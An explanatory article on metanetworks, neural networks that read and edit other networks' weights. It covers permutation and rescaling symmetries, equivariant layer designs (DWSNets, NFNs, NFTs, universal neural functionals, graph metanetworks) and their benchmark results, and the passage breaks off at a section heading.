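# Symmetry-equivariant metanetworks: neural networks that read and edit other networks' weights

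## Why the same network can be written with many different weights

A metanetwork, or weight-space network, is a neural network that takes as input the weights of another neural network, called the input network. Metanetworks perform three kinds of task. They can predict a property of the input network, such as its accuracy on test images. They can label each of its weights, for instance by marking the ones that later training altered. They can also output edited weights that change how the input network behaves.

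*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces how metanetworks developed. The earliest treated the weights as a plain sequence of numbers. Later ones accounted for symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's function unchanged. A network with four weights is enough to show the main symmetries.

### A network with four weights

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant (its bias), and applies a fixed function, the activation, to the sum. The most common activation, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. When every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, the network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

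Take the function

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x).

An example network has one input x, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases. The first hidden neuron has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, and it responds only to positive x. The second has an incoming weight of −1 and an outgoing weight of 3, and it responds only to negative x. Listed with the incoming weights first, the network's weights are (1, −1, 2, 3).

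The order of the two neurons is arbitrary, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Swapping them gives (−1, 1, 3, 2), which differs from the first list in all four places but computes the same function. Permutation symmetry means that reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. Both sets of weights must move together, since swapping only the outgoing weights gives (1, −1, 3, 2), which computes a different function.

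ReLU networks also have a rescaling symmetry. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by any positive factor and dividing its outgoing weight by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. For example, a factor of 10 gives the weights (10, −1, 0.2, 3), and 0.2·ReLU(10x) equals 2·ReLU(x).

| Weights | Origin | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 2, 3) | original | 2 | 3 |
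| (−1, 1, 3, 2) | neurons swapped | 2 | 3 |
| (10, −1, 0.2, 3) | first neuron rescaled | 2 | 3 |
| (1, −1, 3, 2) | outgoing weights swapped alone | 3 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 2.5, 2.5) | average of the first two rows | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows why this matters when using weights as data. The first two lists describe the same network, yet their average outputs zero for every x. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) addresses this problem for merging separately trained networks. It reorders one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible before averaging the weights. After this reordering, the loss (the error that training minimises) did not rise along the straight line between the weights of two independently trained image classifiers. Finding the best match from the weights alone is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers, so the paper uses an approximate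 method that took seconds to minutes.

A network's symmetries depend on its components. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues them. Permutation symmetry holds whenever all neurons in a layer use the same activation. Positive rescaling needs an activation like ReLU, where multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Tanh allows only a sign change, which multiplies all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights by −1. The attention layers of language models have a larger family of symmetries, called general-linear symmetry. When two weight matrices enter the computation only as a product, inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between them changes the weights but not the product.

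### Counting the copies

A hidden layer of n neurons has n! orderings, or about 10⁸⁹ for 64 neurons. In a network with several hidden layers, these counts multiply. Ainsworth and colleagues put the total at 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a three-layer MLP of width 512 and at 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a standard image classifier. By comparison, an upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10⁸². Sign changes add a factor of 2 for every tanh neuron. Reed and Marks (1999) calculate in *Neural Smithing* that orderings and sign changes together give ten neurons 3.7 billion equivalent settings. Rescaling adds infinitely many more because it is continuous.

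The observation about permutations goes back to Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who applied it to training in 1990. If the space of all weight settings (the weight space) consists of repeated copies, training could in principle search only one of them. Hecht-Nielsen constructed a cone-shaped region that contains a reordered version of every possible setting. For a single hidden layer of h neurons, it takes up 1/h of the space. *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* (Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen, 1993) added sign changes and derived minimal search regions for tanh networks, which fill only a minute fraction of weight space. These results did little for ordinary training. Reed and Marks point out that gradient descent moves in small local steps, so it gains nothing from staying inside one cone when all the cones are identical. The copies do matter for a metanetwork, because its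 data come from thousands of separate training runs, each of which ends in an arbitrary copy.

There may be symmetries beyond the known ones. For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that permutations and sign changes account for every case in which two weight settings compute the same function, provided that no neuron is superfluous. In ReLU networks, permutation and rescaling do not account for every case. Zhao and colleagues point out that a single neuron ReLU(ax + b) with a = 0 outputs zero for every x whether b is 0 or −1, yet no rescaling turns one setting into the other. According to *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026), the existence and number of such symmetries remain open questions in general. A metanetwork that respects permutation and rescaling therefore removes the known redundancy, but possibly not all of it.

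### Invariance and equivariance

Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, state the permutation symmetry of an MLP formally. Let the network have M layers with weight matrices W₁, …, W_M and bias vectors b₁, …, b_M, and let hidden layer m have d_m neurons. Each hidden layer can be reordered independently of the others, so the symmetry group is

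G = S_{d₁} × … × S_{d_{M−1}},

where S_d is the set of all d! orderings of d items. An element g of this group consists of one permutation matrix P_m for each hidden layer, and it acts on the weights as follows:

- W₁ becomes P₁ᵀW₁
- W_m becomes P_mᵀ W_m P_{m−1} for the layers in between
- W_M becomes W_M P_{M−1}
- b_m becomes P_mᵀ b_m, except that the last bias, b_M, stays as it is

In words, reordering hidden layer m shuffles the rows of W_m and the columns of W_{m+1} in the same way. For two layers without biases, the proof that the function survives takes one line. The activation σ treats every neuron alike, so it does not matter whether the reordering comes before or after it, and P times its transpose is the identity:

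W₂P σ(PᵀW₁x) = W₂PPᵀ σ(W₁x) = W₂ σ(W₁x).

In the four-weight example, W₁ is the column (1, −1), W₂ is the row (2, 3), and P exchanges two items.

Let v be all the weights and biases together, g·v the result of applying the symmetry g to them, and F the metanetwork. F is invariant if F(g·v) = F(v) for every g and v. It is equivariant if F(g·v) = g·F(v) for every g and v, which means that reordering the input reorders the output in the same way.

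A metanetwork that predicts a property of the whole function should be invariant. The lists (1, −1, 2, 3) and (−1, 1, 3, 2) describe networks with the same accuracy on any test, so a metanetwork that predicts different accuracies for them is wrong about at least one. Labelling or editing individual weights requires equivariance instead. If the correct labels for the first list are (0, 1, 0, 0), marking the weight −1, then the correct labels for the second are (1, 0, 0, 0). Similarly, an edit that doubles the outgoing weight of the first list's first neuron should produce (1, −1, 4, 3) from the first list and (−1, 1, 3, 4) from the second, where that neuron comes second. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) divides its experiments into invariant tasks, such as predicting a classifier's accuracy, and equivariant tasks, such as choosing which weights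 of an untrained network to keep.

Rescaling affects the two equivariant tasks differently. When a neuron's weights grow tenfold, the edited weights should grow tenfold too, but a label such as "altered" should not change. The general definition of equivariance that Navon and colleagues use allows for this, since the group can act differently on the output than on the input.

An ordinary network could in principle learn either property by training on reordered copies of each input network, but with 10⁸⁹ orderings of a single layer, training would cover almost none of them. The alternative is to restrict the metanetwork's layers so that the property holds exactly for every ordering.

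### Predictions from weights before symmetry

The first large experiments had no such restriction. For *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues trained about 120,000 small convolutional networks (CNNs), the standard type for images, whose neurons apply small filters across the picture. Each network had 4,970 weights and classified images from one of four datasets, two of which were in greyscale versions. For each dataset, they used about 30,000 randomly chosen combinations of training settings. Researchers call such a collection a model zoo, and this one, the Small CNN Zoo, became a standard test for metanetworks.

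The team used only one random starting point for each combination of settings. Networks that differ only in their starting point tend to perform almost identically, so if some are in the training data and others in the test data, a predictor can score well by matching test networks to similar ones from training.

Their best predictor received 56 summary statistics instead of the individual weights: the mean, variance and five quantiles of the weights and of the biases in each of the four layers. Later papers call this baseline StatNN. The team measured success with R², which compares the squared error of the predictions with that of the best constant guess; 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the constant. With gradient-boosted decision trees, the layer statistics reached an R² between 0.984 and 0.993 on the four datasets. The full list of 4,970 weights gave 0.970 to 0.989, and the training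 settings alone gave 0.918 to 0.935.

These scores are less impressive than they look because many networks in the zoo never learned anything. Their accuracies cluster around chance, so part of the task is to tell failed training runs from successful ones. For two of the three optimisers, the largest bias in the last layer was enough to separate the strong networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 (small photographs) from those near chance. The best network on that dataset reached only 56% accuracy.

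Transfer to other networks is a harder test. The team measured it with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 for a reversed ordering to 1 for a perfect one. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a τ of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are in the right order. Predictors fitted on one dataset and applied to another had a τ between 0.60 and 0.80. A predictor fitted on the small CNNs also ranked 216 much larger networks, though less well, with a τ between 0.28 and 0.59 depending on their width.

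The success of layer statistics is related to symmetry, because a mean or a quantile does not depend on the order of the numbers, which makes the baseline invariant to permutations. But the baseline is also invariant to changes that alter the network's function. In the four-weight example, (1, −1, 2, 3) and (1, −1, 3, 2) have identical statistics in both layers but compute different functions. The statistics discard which incoming weight belongs with which outgoing weight. An equivariant metanetwork can keep that information, and comparing it with StatNN indicates how much the information helps on a given task.

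In the same month, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, tried to infer from a network's weights how it had been trained. They trained 16,000 CNNs on five image datasets and saved each at 20 points during training, which gave 320,000 sets of weights. Their classifiers included a CNN that ran along the flat list of 92,868 weights and a linear classifier that used 480 layer statistics. On successfully trained networks, the CNN could identify the dataset, optimiser, activation and initialisation method with fairly high accuracy, and the linear classifier was often nearly as accurate. Only the batch size, the number of images per training step, was hard to identify. Even 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of an average network, were enough to infer much about the training.

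The traces could be partly interpreted. The dataset left its clearest traces in the filters of the first layer, which respond to edges in the images, and the optimiser left traces in the biases of the convolutional layers. Eilertsen and colleagues thought this could help explain networks but was also a privacy risk, since published weights reveal details of their training.

The two experiments concern different kinds of property. Accuracy is a function-level property: it depends only on the function the network computes, so a metanetwork predicting it loses nothing by ignoring every symmetry. The size of the initial weights can leave a trace in the scale of the trained weights, and rescaling can erase that trace without changing the function. The scale of a layer is therefore a weight-level property, which can differ between two weight settings with the same function. A metanetwork that treats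 rescaled networks as identical could discard evidence relevant to an audit of a model's history.

### From small images to audits

Much of the later work uses another kind of model zoo, made of implicit neural representations (INRs). An INR is a small network trained to store a single image or shape. For an image, it takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns the colour there; for a three-dimensional shape, it takes the coordinates of a point and typically returns the distance to the surface. A dataset of images can therefore be turned into a dataset of networks, and a metanetwork can classify or edit the images by operating on the weights. INRs are convenient for testing because they take little compute to train and the correct answer, such as the digit in the picture, is known. For detection tasks, such as picking out tampered models, a common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a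 detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

The models that people most want to inspect are unlike INRs and small image classifiers. Public repositories now hold millions of trained networks, as Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026) note in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*. Each network's weights carry traces of its task and training, but no single weight means anything on its own. Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, list the questions that arise when third parties modify and republish language models: what data a model was trained on, whether someone has altered it, and where. A person or program looking for the answers in the raw weights must first learn to ignore the arbitrary order and scale of the neurons. A network that ignores them by construction might be able to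 find the answers instead.

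## Layers that share parameters across neurons

The first metanetworks with built-in permutation symmetry were deep weight-space networks (DWSNets), which Navon and colleagues presented in January 2023, and neural functional networks (NFNs), which Zhou and colleagues presented that February. Both designs alternate between linear layers, where each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and an activation that acts on each number separately. The activation is equivariant because it treats all positions alike, and a chain of equivariant steps is also equivariant, so the designers only had to find linear layers that were equivariant.

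### The layer for a single matrix

The rows and columns of a weight matrix between two hidden layers can come in any order. An unrestricted linear layer that maps this matrix to a new one of the same size has a separate parameter for the effect of each old entry on each new entry. (Parameters are the metanetwork's own adjustable numbers, not the weights it reads.) A 2 × 2 matrix therefore requires 4 × 4 = 16 parameters, and a 32 × 32 matrix requires more than a million.

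Equivariance forces most of these parameters to be equal. Let θ(jk, pq) be the influence of the old entry in row p and column q on the new entry in row j and column k. If σ reorders the rows and τ reorders the columns, the influence has to move with the entries:

θ(σ(j)τ(k), σ(p)τ(q)) = θ(jk, pq).

A parameter can therefore depend only on relations that survive every reordering. Two entries in the same row stay in the same row, and two entries in the same column stay in the same column, but nothing else about their positions survives. This leaves four cases, with one parameter each, however large the matrix is:

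- α, if the old and new entries have the same position
- β, if they share only a row
- γ, if they share only a column
- δ, if they share neither

For a 2 × 2 matrix, the 16 parameters form the following pattern.

| New entry | from old (1,1) | from old (1,2) | from old (2,1) | from old (2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | α | β | γ | δ |
| (1,2) | β | α | δ | γ |
| (2,1) | γ | δ | α | β |
| (2,2) | δ | γ | β | α |

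The layer becomes easier to compute when written with whole sums. The rest of a row is the row sum minus the entry itself, and the same goes for columns, so regrouping the terms gives

new entry = a·(old entry) + b·(row sum) + c·(column sum) + d·(total sum),

where a = α − β − γ + δ, b = β − δ, c = γ − δ and d = δ.

For W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], the row sums are 3 and 7, the column sums are 4 and 6, and the total is 10. With a = 1 and b = c = d = 0.1, the new top-left entry is 1 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.7, and the whole output is [[2.7, 3.9], [5.1, 6.3]]. Swapping the rows of W swaps the row sums but leaves the column sums and the total unchanged, so the output becomes [[5.1, 6.3], [2.7, 3.9]], which is the earlier output with its rows swapped.

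Hartford and colleagues had already published this single-matrix layer in 2018, for data about interactions between two sets. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had also described how to find which parameters must be equal under general permutation symmetries in 2017, before metanetworks. The DWSNets and NFN papers contributed the version of the layer that handles all of a network's matrices and biases at once.

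### Linking neighbouring layers

In a full network, the rows of one matrix and the columns of the next share a permutation. This creates additional relations that reordering preserves, and each one adds a term to the layer.

Take the weight that runs from neuron k in one layer to neuron j in the next. In the layer that Zhou and colleagues derived, its new value is a weighted sum of the following:

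- the old weight
- the sum of the weights entering j and the sum of those leaving j
- the sum of the weights entering k and the sum of those leaving k
- the biases of j and k
- the total of every weight matrix and every bias vector in the network

Within a single matrix, the row sum adds the weights entering neuron j, and the column sum adds the weights leaving neuron k. The weights leaving j are in the next matrix, and the weights entering k are in the previous one. The new bias of neuron j is likewise a weighted sum of its old bias, the weights entering and leaving j, and the totals.

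Both papers prove that these layers include every linear map that is equivariant to the chosen permutations. Navon and colleagues divide the layer into blocks, one for each pair of weight matrices or bias vectors, and show that each block has exactly as many parameters as there are independent equivariant maps.

A practical metanetwork stores several numbers, called channels, for each weight of the input network. Each coefficient then becomes a small matrix that mixes the channels. Channels also let NFNs read convolutional networks. A filter's values have a fixed spatial order, so Zhou and colleagues treat them as additional channels of the connection between two neurons.

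### Inputs, outputs and the read-out

The neurons in the first and last layers usually have a fixed order. In an INR of an image, for example, one input is the horizontal coordinate and the other is the vertical. Zhou and colleagues therefore built two variants of the NFN.

NFN-HNP (hidden neuron permutation) assumes that only the hidden neurons can be permuted. This is the correct symmetry, and the resulting layer is mathematically equivalent to the DWSNet layer. However, it needs separate parameters for individual inputs and outputs. For an MLP that reads 28 × 28 images, just the block that maps the first weight matrix to itself has 2 × 784² parameters, or about 1.2 million, for each pair of channels.

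NFN-NP (for "neuron permutation") treats the input and output neurons as interchangeable too, so its parameter count depends only on the number of layers and channels. This assumption alone is too strong, because a metanetwork that made it would give the same answer for an image and its reflection across the diagonal, which differ only by a swap of the two coordinates. Zhou and colleagues correct this by attaching position codes to the weights and biases of the first and last layers to distinguish the individual input and output neurons.

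For a task such as predicting accuracy, the metanetwork must end with an invariant step, called a read-out. The NFN-NP read-out sums or averages each weight matrix and each bias vector, and an ordinary MLP turns the results into a prediction. NFN-HNP also keeps separate values for each input and output neuron.

The network with four weights shows how this differs from StatNN, which cannot tell (1, −1, 2, 3) and (1, −1, 3, 2) apart. Suppose that an equivariant layer adds to each outgoing weight three times the weight entering the same hidden neuron, and that ReLU and a sum follow:

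| Weights | Updated outgoing weights | After ReLU | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 2, 3), original | 5, 0 | 5, 0 | 5 |
| (−1, 1, 3, 2), neurons swapped | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 5 |
| (1, −1, 3, 2), different function | 6, −1 | 6, 0 | 6 |

The reordered copy gets the same value as the original, while the network with a different function gets a different value. The term that links neighbouring layers makes this possible.

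### Attention in place of sums

A plain sum gives every weight in a row the same influence. *Neural Functional Transformers* (2023) replaces the sums with attention, the mechanism used in language models. Attention computes a weighted average in which each item's influence depends on how well it matches the item being updated.

Attention between all individual weights would be equivariant to neuron permutations, but also to any other shuffling of the weights, including moves between layers that change the network's function. The neural functional transformer (NFT) avoids these extra symmetries by comparing whole rows and columns. A row of one matrix lists the weights from every neuron in a hidden layer to one neuron in the next layer, and a column of the previous matrix lists the weights from one earlier neuron to every neuron in that hidden layer. Attention multiplies the two lists position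 by position, so the comparison stays the same only if both lists are reordered in the same way. With an added code for each layer, the NFT layer is provably equivariant to neuron permutations and to no other rearrangement of the weights.

This requires more computation. For layers of width n, the row and column comparisons take a number of steps proportional to n³, which becomes computationally demanding for wide networks. Large NFTs were also hard to train stably.

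### Deriving the layer automatically

DWSNets and NFNs cover simple feedforward networks. Other architectures reuse neurons in more complicated ways, and each would need its own derivation. *Universal Neural Functionals* (Zhou, Finn and Harrison, 2024) automates the derivation. Its algorithm takes a list of the weight arrays and the permutation that acts on each dimension, and returns the terms of the layer.

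For a single matrix, the algorithm starts from four indices: the row and column of the new entry and the row and column of the old one. It lists every way to divide these indices into groups, with the rule that indices may share a group only if the same permutation acts on them. Indices in the same group must be equal, and the layer sums over any group that contains only old indices. When rows and columns permute independently, the new row can join only the old row, and the new column only the old column. Each pair is either together or apart, which gives four divisions:

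| New and old row | New and old column | Term |
|---|---|---|
| together | together | old entry |
| together | apart | row sum |
| apart | together | column sum |
| apart | apart | total sum |

Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, need more terms. A recurrent matrix connects a layer's neurons to the same neurons at the next step, so a single permutation acts on both rows and columns. Any of the four indices can then be grouped together, which allows 15 possible groupings. Some of the extra terms treat the diagonal separately, because it holds each neuron's connection to itself and no reordering of the neurons can move those weights off it.

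To test the universal neural functional (UNF), Zhou, Finn and Harrison trained 10,000 recurrent networks to do arithmetic on text such as "15+20=" and predicted each network's success rate from its weights. The UNF reached a Kendall's τ of 0.897 on the test networks, against 0.884 for StatNN. This is a small gain. Ignoring ties, it raises the share of correctly ordered pairs from 94.2% to 94.8%.

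"Universal Neural Functionals" also tests UNFs as learned optimisers, networks that compute the weight updates while another network trains. In four small tasks, including two with language models, UNFs usually reached the lowest training loss, though older designs came close in some. For convolutional networks, the UNF wrongly treated the positions within a filter as interchangeable, yet it still did better than an NFN. The paper suggests that the UNF may have been easier to train because it had fewer parameters.

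### The first experiments

The original experiments, from 2023, established that building in the symmetry helps, though they are now mainly of historical interest. The most common task was to classify the image stored in an INR. Navon and colleagues trained one INR for each image in MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), each from a new random starting point. For each dataset, they used 55,000 INRs for training and 10,000 for testing. Both datasets have ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy.

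| Method | MNIST (%) | Fashion-MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP on the flat list of weights | 17.6 | 19.9 |
| Transformer on rows of weights | 26.6 | 27.0 |
| MLP trained on reordered copies | 29.3 | 22.8 |
| MLP after aligning the neurons | 59.0 | 47.8 |
| DWSNet | 85.7 | 67.1 |

Zhou and colleagues reported higher scores for NFN-NP, with 92.9% on MNIST, 75.6% on Fashion-MNIST and 46.6% on INRs of CIFAR-10 photographs. Comparing these scores with those of DWSNets is misleading because Zhou and colleagues trained 10 or 20 INRs for each training image. When Navon and colleagues also used ten INRs per image, the DWSNet's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose to 75.1%, so most of NFN-NP's apparent advantage on that dataset came from the extra INRs. In the NFN experiments, NFN-NP did slightly better than NFN-HNP on all three image datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it had 35% as many parameters.

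The NFT brought a larger improvement on CIFAR-10 as part of a two-stage method called INR2Array. An encoder first learns to compress an INR's weights into an array from which a decoder can rebuild the image. A separate classifier then learns from the arrays. With an NFT as the encoder, accuracy reached 98.5% on MNIST, 79.3% on Fashion-MNIST and 63.4% on CIFAR-10. With an NFN encoder, the same method reached only 45.4% on CIFAR-10, no better than an NFN that classified the weights directly. The gain on CIFAR-10 therefore depended on the NFT's attention layers and not on compression alone.

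The researchers used the Small CNN Zoo again to test accuracy prediction. The table gives Kendall's τ on two of its datasets, greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

| Predictor | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0.915 | 0.843 |
| NFN-NP | 0.922 | 0.856 |
| NFT | 0.926 | 0.858 |
| NFN-HNP | 0.934 | 0.931 |

On CIFAR-10, all four predictors perform similarly. On SVHN, NFN-HNP puts about 3.5% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 8% for StatNN. Most of this improvement came from treating the inputs and outputs as fixed, since NFN-NP and the NFT barely beat StatNN. This may be because the NFN-HNP read-out keeps each last-layer bias separate. Unterthiner and colleagues had found that the largest of these biases could separate many successful networks from failed ones.

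Zhou and colleagues also tested an equivariant task, choosing which weights of an untrained network to keep. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork that can train to the same accuracy as the whole. The usual way to look for one is to train the full network, remove the smallest weights and restore the rest to their initial values. Zhou and colleagues trained NFNs on 400 examples of initial weights and the selections this procedure made, then used them to select weights in new networks. Each selection kept 5% of the weights.

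| Selection of weights | CNN on CIFAR-10 (%) | MLP on MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.1 | 89.6 |
| NFN-NP | 41.4 | 94.8 |
| NFN that treats each weight separately | 42.6 | 95.0 |
| Usual procedure, which requires training | 44.0 | 96.2 |
| All weights kept | 63.1 | 97.8 |

The NFN came close to the usual procedure without training the network first, but the terms that connect different weights contributed nothing, since a version that processed each weight in isolation did at least as well. For the MLPs, it had learned roughly to remove the weights with the smallest initial values. The experiment therefore shows that the task is partly predictable, but it provides little evidence about the value of modelling how neurons connect. On image editing, however, the version without the connecting terms did much worse.

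### Could augmentation or sorting do as well?

Two simpler methods would let researchers use standard architectures despite the arbitrary order of neurons. Augmentation means training the metanetwork on randomly reordered copies of each input network. Alignment means putting the neurons of all the input networks into a matching order before training.

Augmentation worked poorly in the early experiments. It raised the MLP of Navon and colleagues from 17.6% to 29.3% on MNIST, far below the DWSNet's 85.7%. Model size does not seem to be the main reason, because Zhou and colleagues enlarged their MLPs to about as many parameters as the NFNs, and test accuracy on MNIST still reached only 21%. Without augmentation, the larger MLPs fitted 73% to 78% of the training examples but classified only about 16% of the test examples correctly, so they had mostly memorised. With augmentation, they fitted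 only about 20% of the training examples, so the reordering had prevented memorisation, but the MLPs had not learned the symmetry.

A transformer fared no better. In *Improved Generalization of Weight Space Networks via Augmentations*, Shamsian, Navon and colleagues (2024) report that random reordering raised its accuracy on Fashion-MNIST INRs from 27.6% to 28.9%, while a DWSNet reached 68.3% on the same data. Augmentation was no substitute for equivariance in these small baselines, though a much larger model trained on many more copies might close some of the gap.

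Alignment is a stronger alternative. It raised the MLP's score on MNIST to 59.0%, about twice the score with augmentation. It also did fairly well when Navon and colleagues edited the weights of CIFAR-10 classifiers to adapt them to distorted images. The unedited classifiers were 60.9% accurate on these images. Edits from an MLP with aligned inputs raised this to 67.7%, and those from a DWSNet raised it to 71.4%.

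These scores may understate what alignment could achieve, because Navon and colleagues could not run the full procedure. They used the matching method from *Git Re-Basin*, which repeatedly aligns each network with the average of the others. On the MNIST INRs, the method had not finished one round after more than 24 hours at its default precision. They therefore lowered the precision, aligned a random sample of 1,000 networks, and matched all the others to the average of that sample. A better method might align the inputs better, but every new input network would still have to be matched, a step that an equivariant metanetwork does not need.

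### What equivariance leaves unsolved

Equivariant metanetworks still generalise poorly in some settings. Shamsian and colleagues trained a DWSNet to classify the three-dimensional objects in ModelNet40, a dataset with 40 classes, from their INRs. It was 16% accurate, whereas networks that take points on the objects' surfaces as input reach about 90%.

Shamsian and colleagues attribute much of the problem to a lack of variety in the training data. Two INRs that start from different random weights can store the same image without being reordered copies of each other. Their weights may differ by a symmetry that the metanetwork does not respect, or the two functions may differ slightly. Shamsian and colleagues call each such INR a neural view of the image. With ten views per object instead of one, the DWSNet's accuracy rose from 16.2% to 30.3% on ModelNet40 and from 68.3% to 76.0% on Fashion-MNIST.

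Another experiment kept the number of training INRs at 10,000 and varied how many came from the same image. Training on ten INRs for each of 1,000 images gave about the same test accuracy as one INR for each of 10,000 images. Making the metanetwork smaller did not help, which also suggests that the data were the limiting factor.

Training ten INRs for every object takes a lot of compute, so the team looked for augmentations that create variety from existing weights. Reordering neurons doesn't help, because an invariant metanetwork gives the same output for every order. The team's INRs use sine activations, which allow the same sign changes as tanh, so they tried random sign flips that leave each INR's function unchanged. The flips raised the DWSNet's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 68.3% to 71.4% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 39.4% to 31.0%.

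The most reliable augmentation was MixUp, which averages two training examples and their labels in random proportions. Applied to a DWSNet with a single view per image, it gave the following results:

| Training method | ModelNet40 (%) | Fashion-MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 16.2 | 68.3 | 39.4 |
| MixUp | 27.0 | 74.4 | 41.2 |
| MixUp after aligning the two INRs | 27.4 | 75.7 | 42.8 |

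On Fashion-MNIST, aligned MixUp with one view per image nearly matched ten views without augmentation. Alignment added little, although averaging unaligned networks can produce a meaningless function, as it did for the network with four weights. For a metanetwork that reads its input as a graph, plain MixUp did slightly better than aligned MixUp on Fashion-MNIST. Shamsian and colleagues suspect that their approximate matching was too poor, partly because it ignored sign flips. Augmentation and alignment are useful additions to an equivariant metanetwork, but neither replaced it in these tests.

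### One architecture at a time

The main restriction of these designs is that each metanetwork accepts only one input architecture. Each coefficient is tied to particular layers, for example setting how much the second matrix influences the third, so a metanetwork for three-layer networks has no coefficients for a fourth layer. In DWSNets and NFN-HNP, the coefficients also depend on the number of inputs and outputs. Navon and colleagues suggest sharing coefficients among the inner layers as a possible remedy. They also found DWSNets hard to train on some tasks, probably because good starting parameters were difficult to find.

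Universal neural functionals remove the need to derive layers by hand, including for recurrent networks and transformers, but each architecture still needs its own separately trained metanetwork. Zhou, Finn and Harrison leave open how a single metanetwork could handle different architectures. They also warn that the number of terms grows quickly when weight arrays have many dimensions. An auditor using these methods to check a public repository would need a separate metanetwork, and a separate model zoo to train it on, for every architecture in the repository.

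## Reading a network as a graph

Graph metanetworks (GMNs) tie their parameters to neurons and connections in general instead of to particular layers, so one GMN could read every architecture in a repository. They turn the input network into a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, and process it with a graph neural network. Zhang, Kofinas and Zhang described an early version for MLPs in *Neural Networks Are Graphs!* (2023), and two fuller designs followed within a year. Lim, Maron and colleagues introduced the name GMN in *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (2023). Kofinas, Knyazev and colleagues call their version a neural graph in *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (2024).

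### Nodes, edges and messages

In the basic construction, each neuron becomes a node that carries its bias, and each weight becomes an edge from the sending neuron to the receiving one. The inputs and outputs also get nodes. The network from the first section, f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x), becomes a graph with four nodes: the input x, the hidden neurons A and B, and the output y. Its edges are x→A with weight 1, x→B with weight −1, A→y with weight 2 and B→y with weight 3.

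The lists (1, −1, 2, 3) and (−1, 1, 3, 2) give the same graph because they differ only in the order of the hidden neurons, and the nodes of a graph have no order.

A graph neural network stores some numbers, called features, for every node and edge, and updates them in rounds. In each round, every node collects messages from its neighbours. Ma and colleagues give a simple version for MLPs. Let h_i be the features of node i and e(j→i) the features of the edge from j to i. They start as functions of the bias and the weight:

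h_i = ψ_v(b_i) and e(j→i) = ψ_e(W_ij).

Each round then computes the following:

- the forward message from j to i: ψ_f(e(j→i), h_j)
- the backward message from k to i, against the direction of the edge i→k: ψ_b(e(i→k), h_k)
- the new h_i: ψ_h(h_i, sum of forward messages, sum of backward messages)
- the new e(j→i): ψ_u(e(j→i), h_j, h_i)

After the last round, a read-out pools the nodes into one prediction:

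prediction = ρ(Σ_i ψ_r(h_i)).

ρ and every ψ are small MLPs. For the read-out, Lim and colleagues instead average the final edge features, while Kofinas and colleagues concatenate the features of the output nodes, whose order is fixed. For labelling or editing, the metanetwork skips the read-out and takes each weight's new value from its edge.

Without backward messages, the weights of later layers could not influence the features of earlier neurons. Messages travel only one edge per round. Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026) note in *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* that a metanetwork of this kind therefore needs at least as many rounds as the input network has layers before information can cross the whole graph. Kofinas and colleagues built a message-passing version, NG-GNN, and a transformer version, NG-T, in which attention connects every pair of nodes directly.

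### Why equivariance comes free

DWSNets and NFNs required a derivation of which of their parameters must be equal. A graph neural network does not need this derivation, because it applies the same functions at every node and edge, and a sum of messages does not depend on their order. Reordering the nodes reorders the output features in the same way and otherwise leaves them unchanged.

The same sharing lets one metanetwork read networks of different sizes. Making a network wider or deeper adds nodes to its graph, but the ψ functions keep the same number of parameters. This guarantees that the metanetwork can accept the larger network, but not that its predictions will be accurate.

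Lim and colleagues also use the graph to find an architecture's permutation symmetries. They define an automorphism as a reordering of the nodes that preserves which nodes are connected, leaves input, output and bias nodes in place, and keeps shared weights shared. Moving the weights along with the nodes leaves the network's function unchanged. They prove this layer by layer. The input nodes stay in place, so their values are the same. If the values in the earlier layers have moved with their nodes, each neuron in the next layer adds up the same products as before.

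For an MLP, the automorphisms are exactly the reorderings within hidden layers. In more complicated architectures, the symmetries are harder to find by inspection. A residual connection, for example, adds a layer's input to its output, so the neurons at its two ends must be reordered together, a constraint that the graph's extra edges enforce.

### Convolutions, residual connections and normalisation

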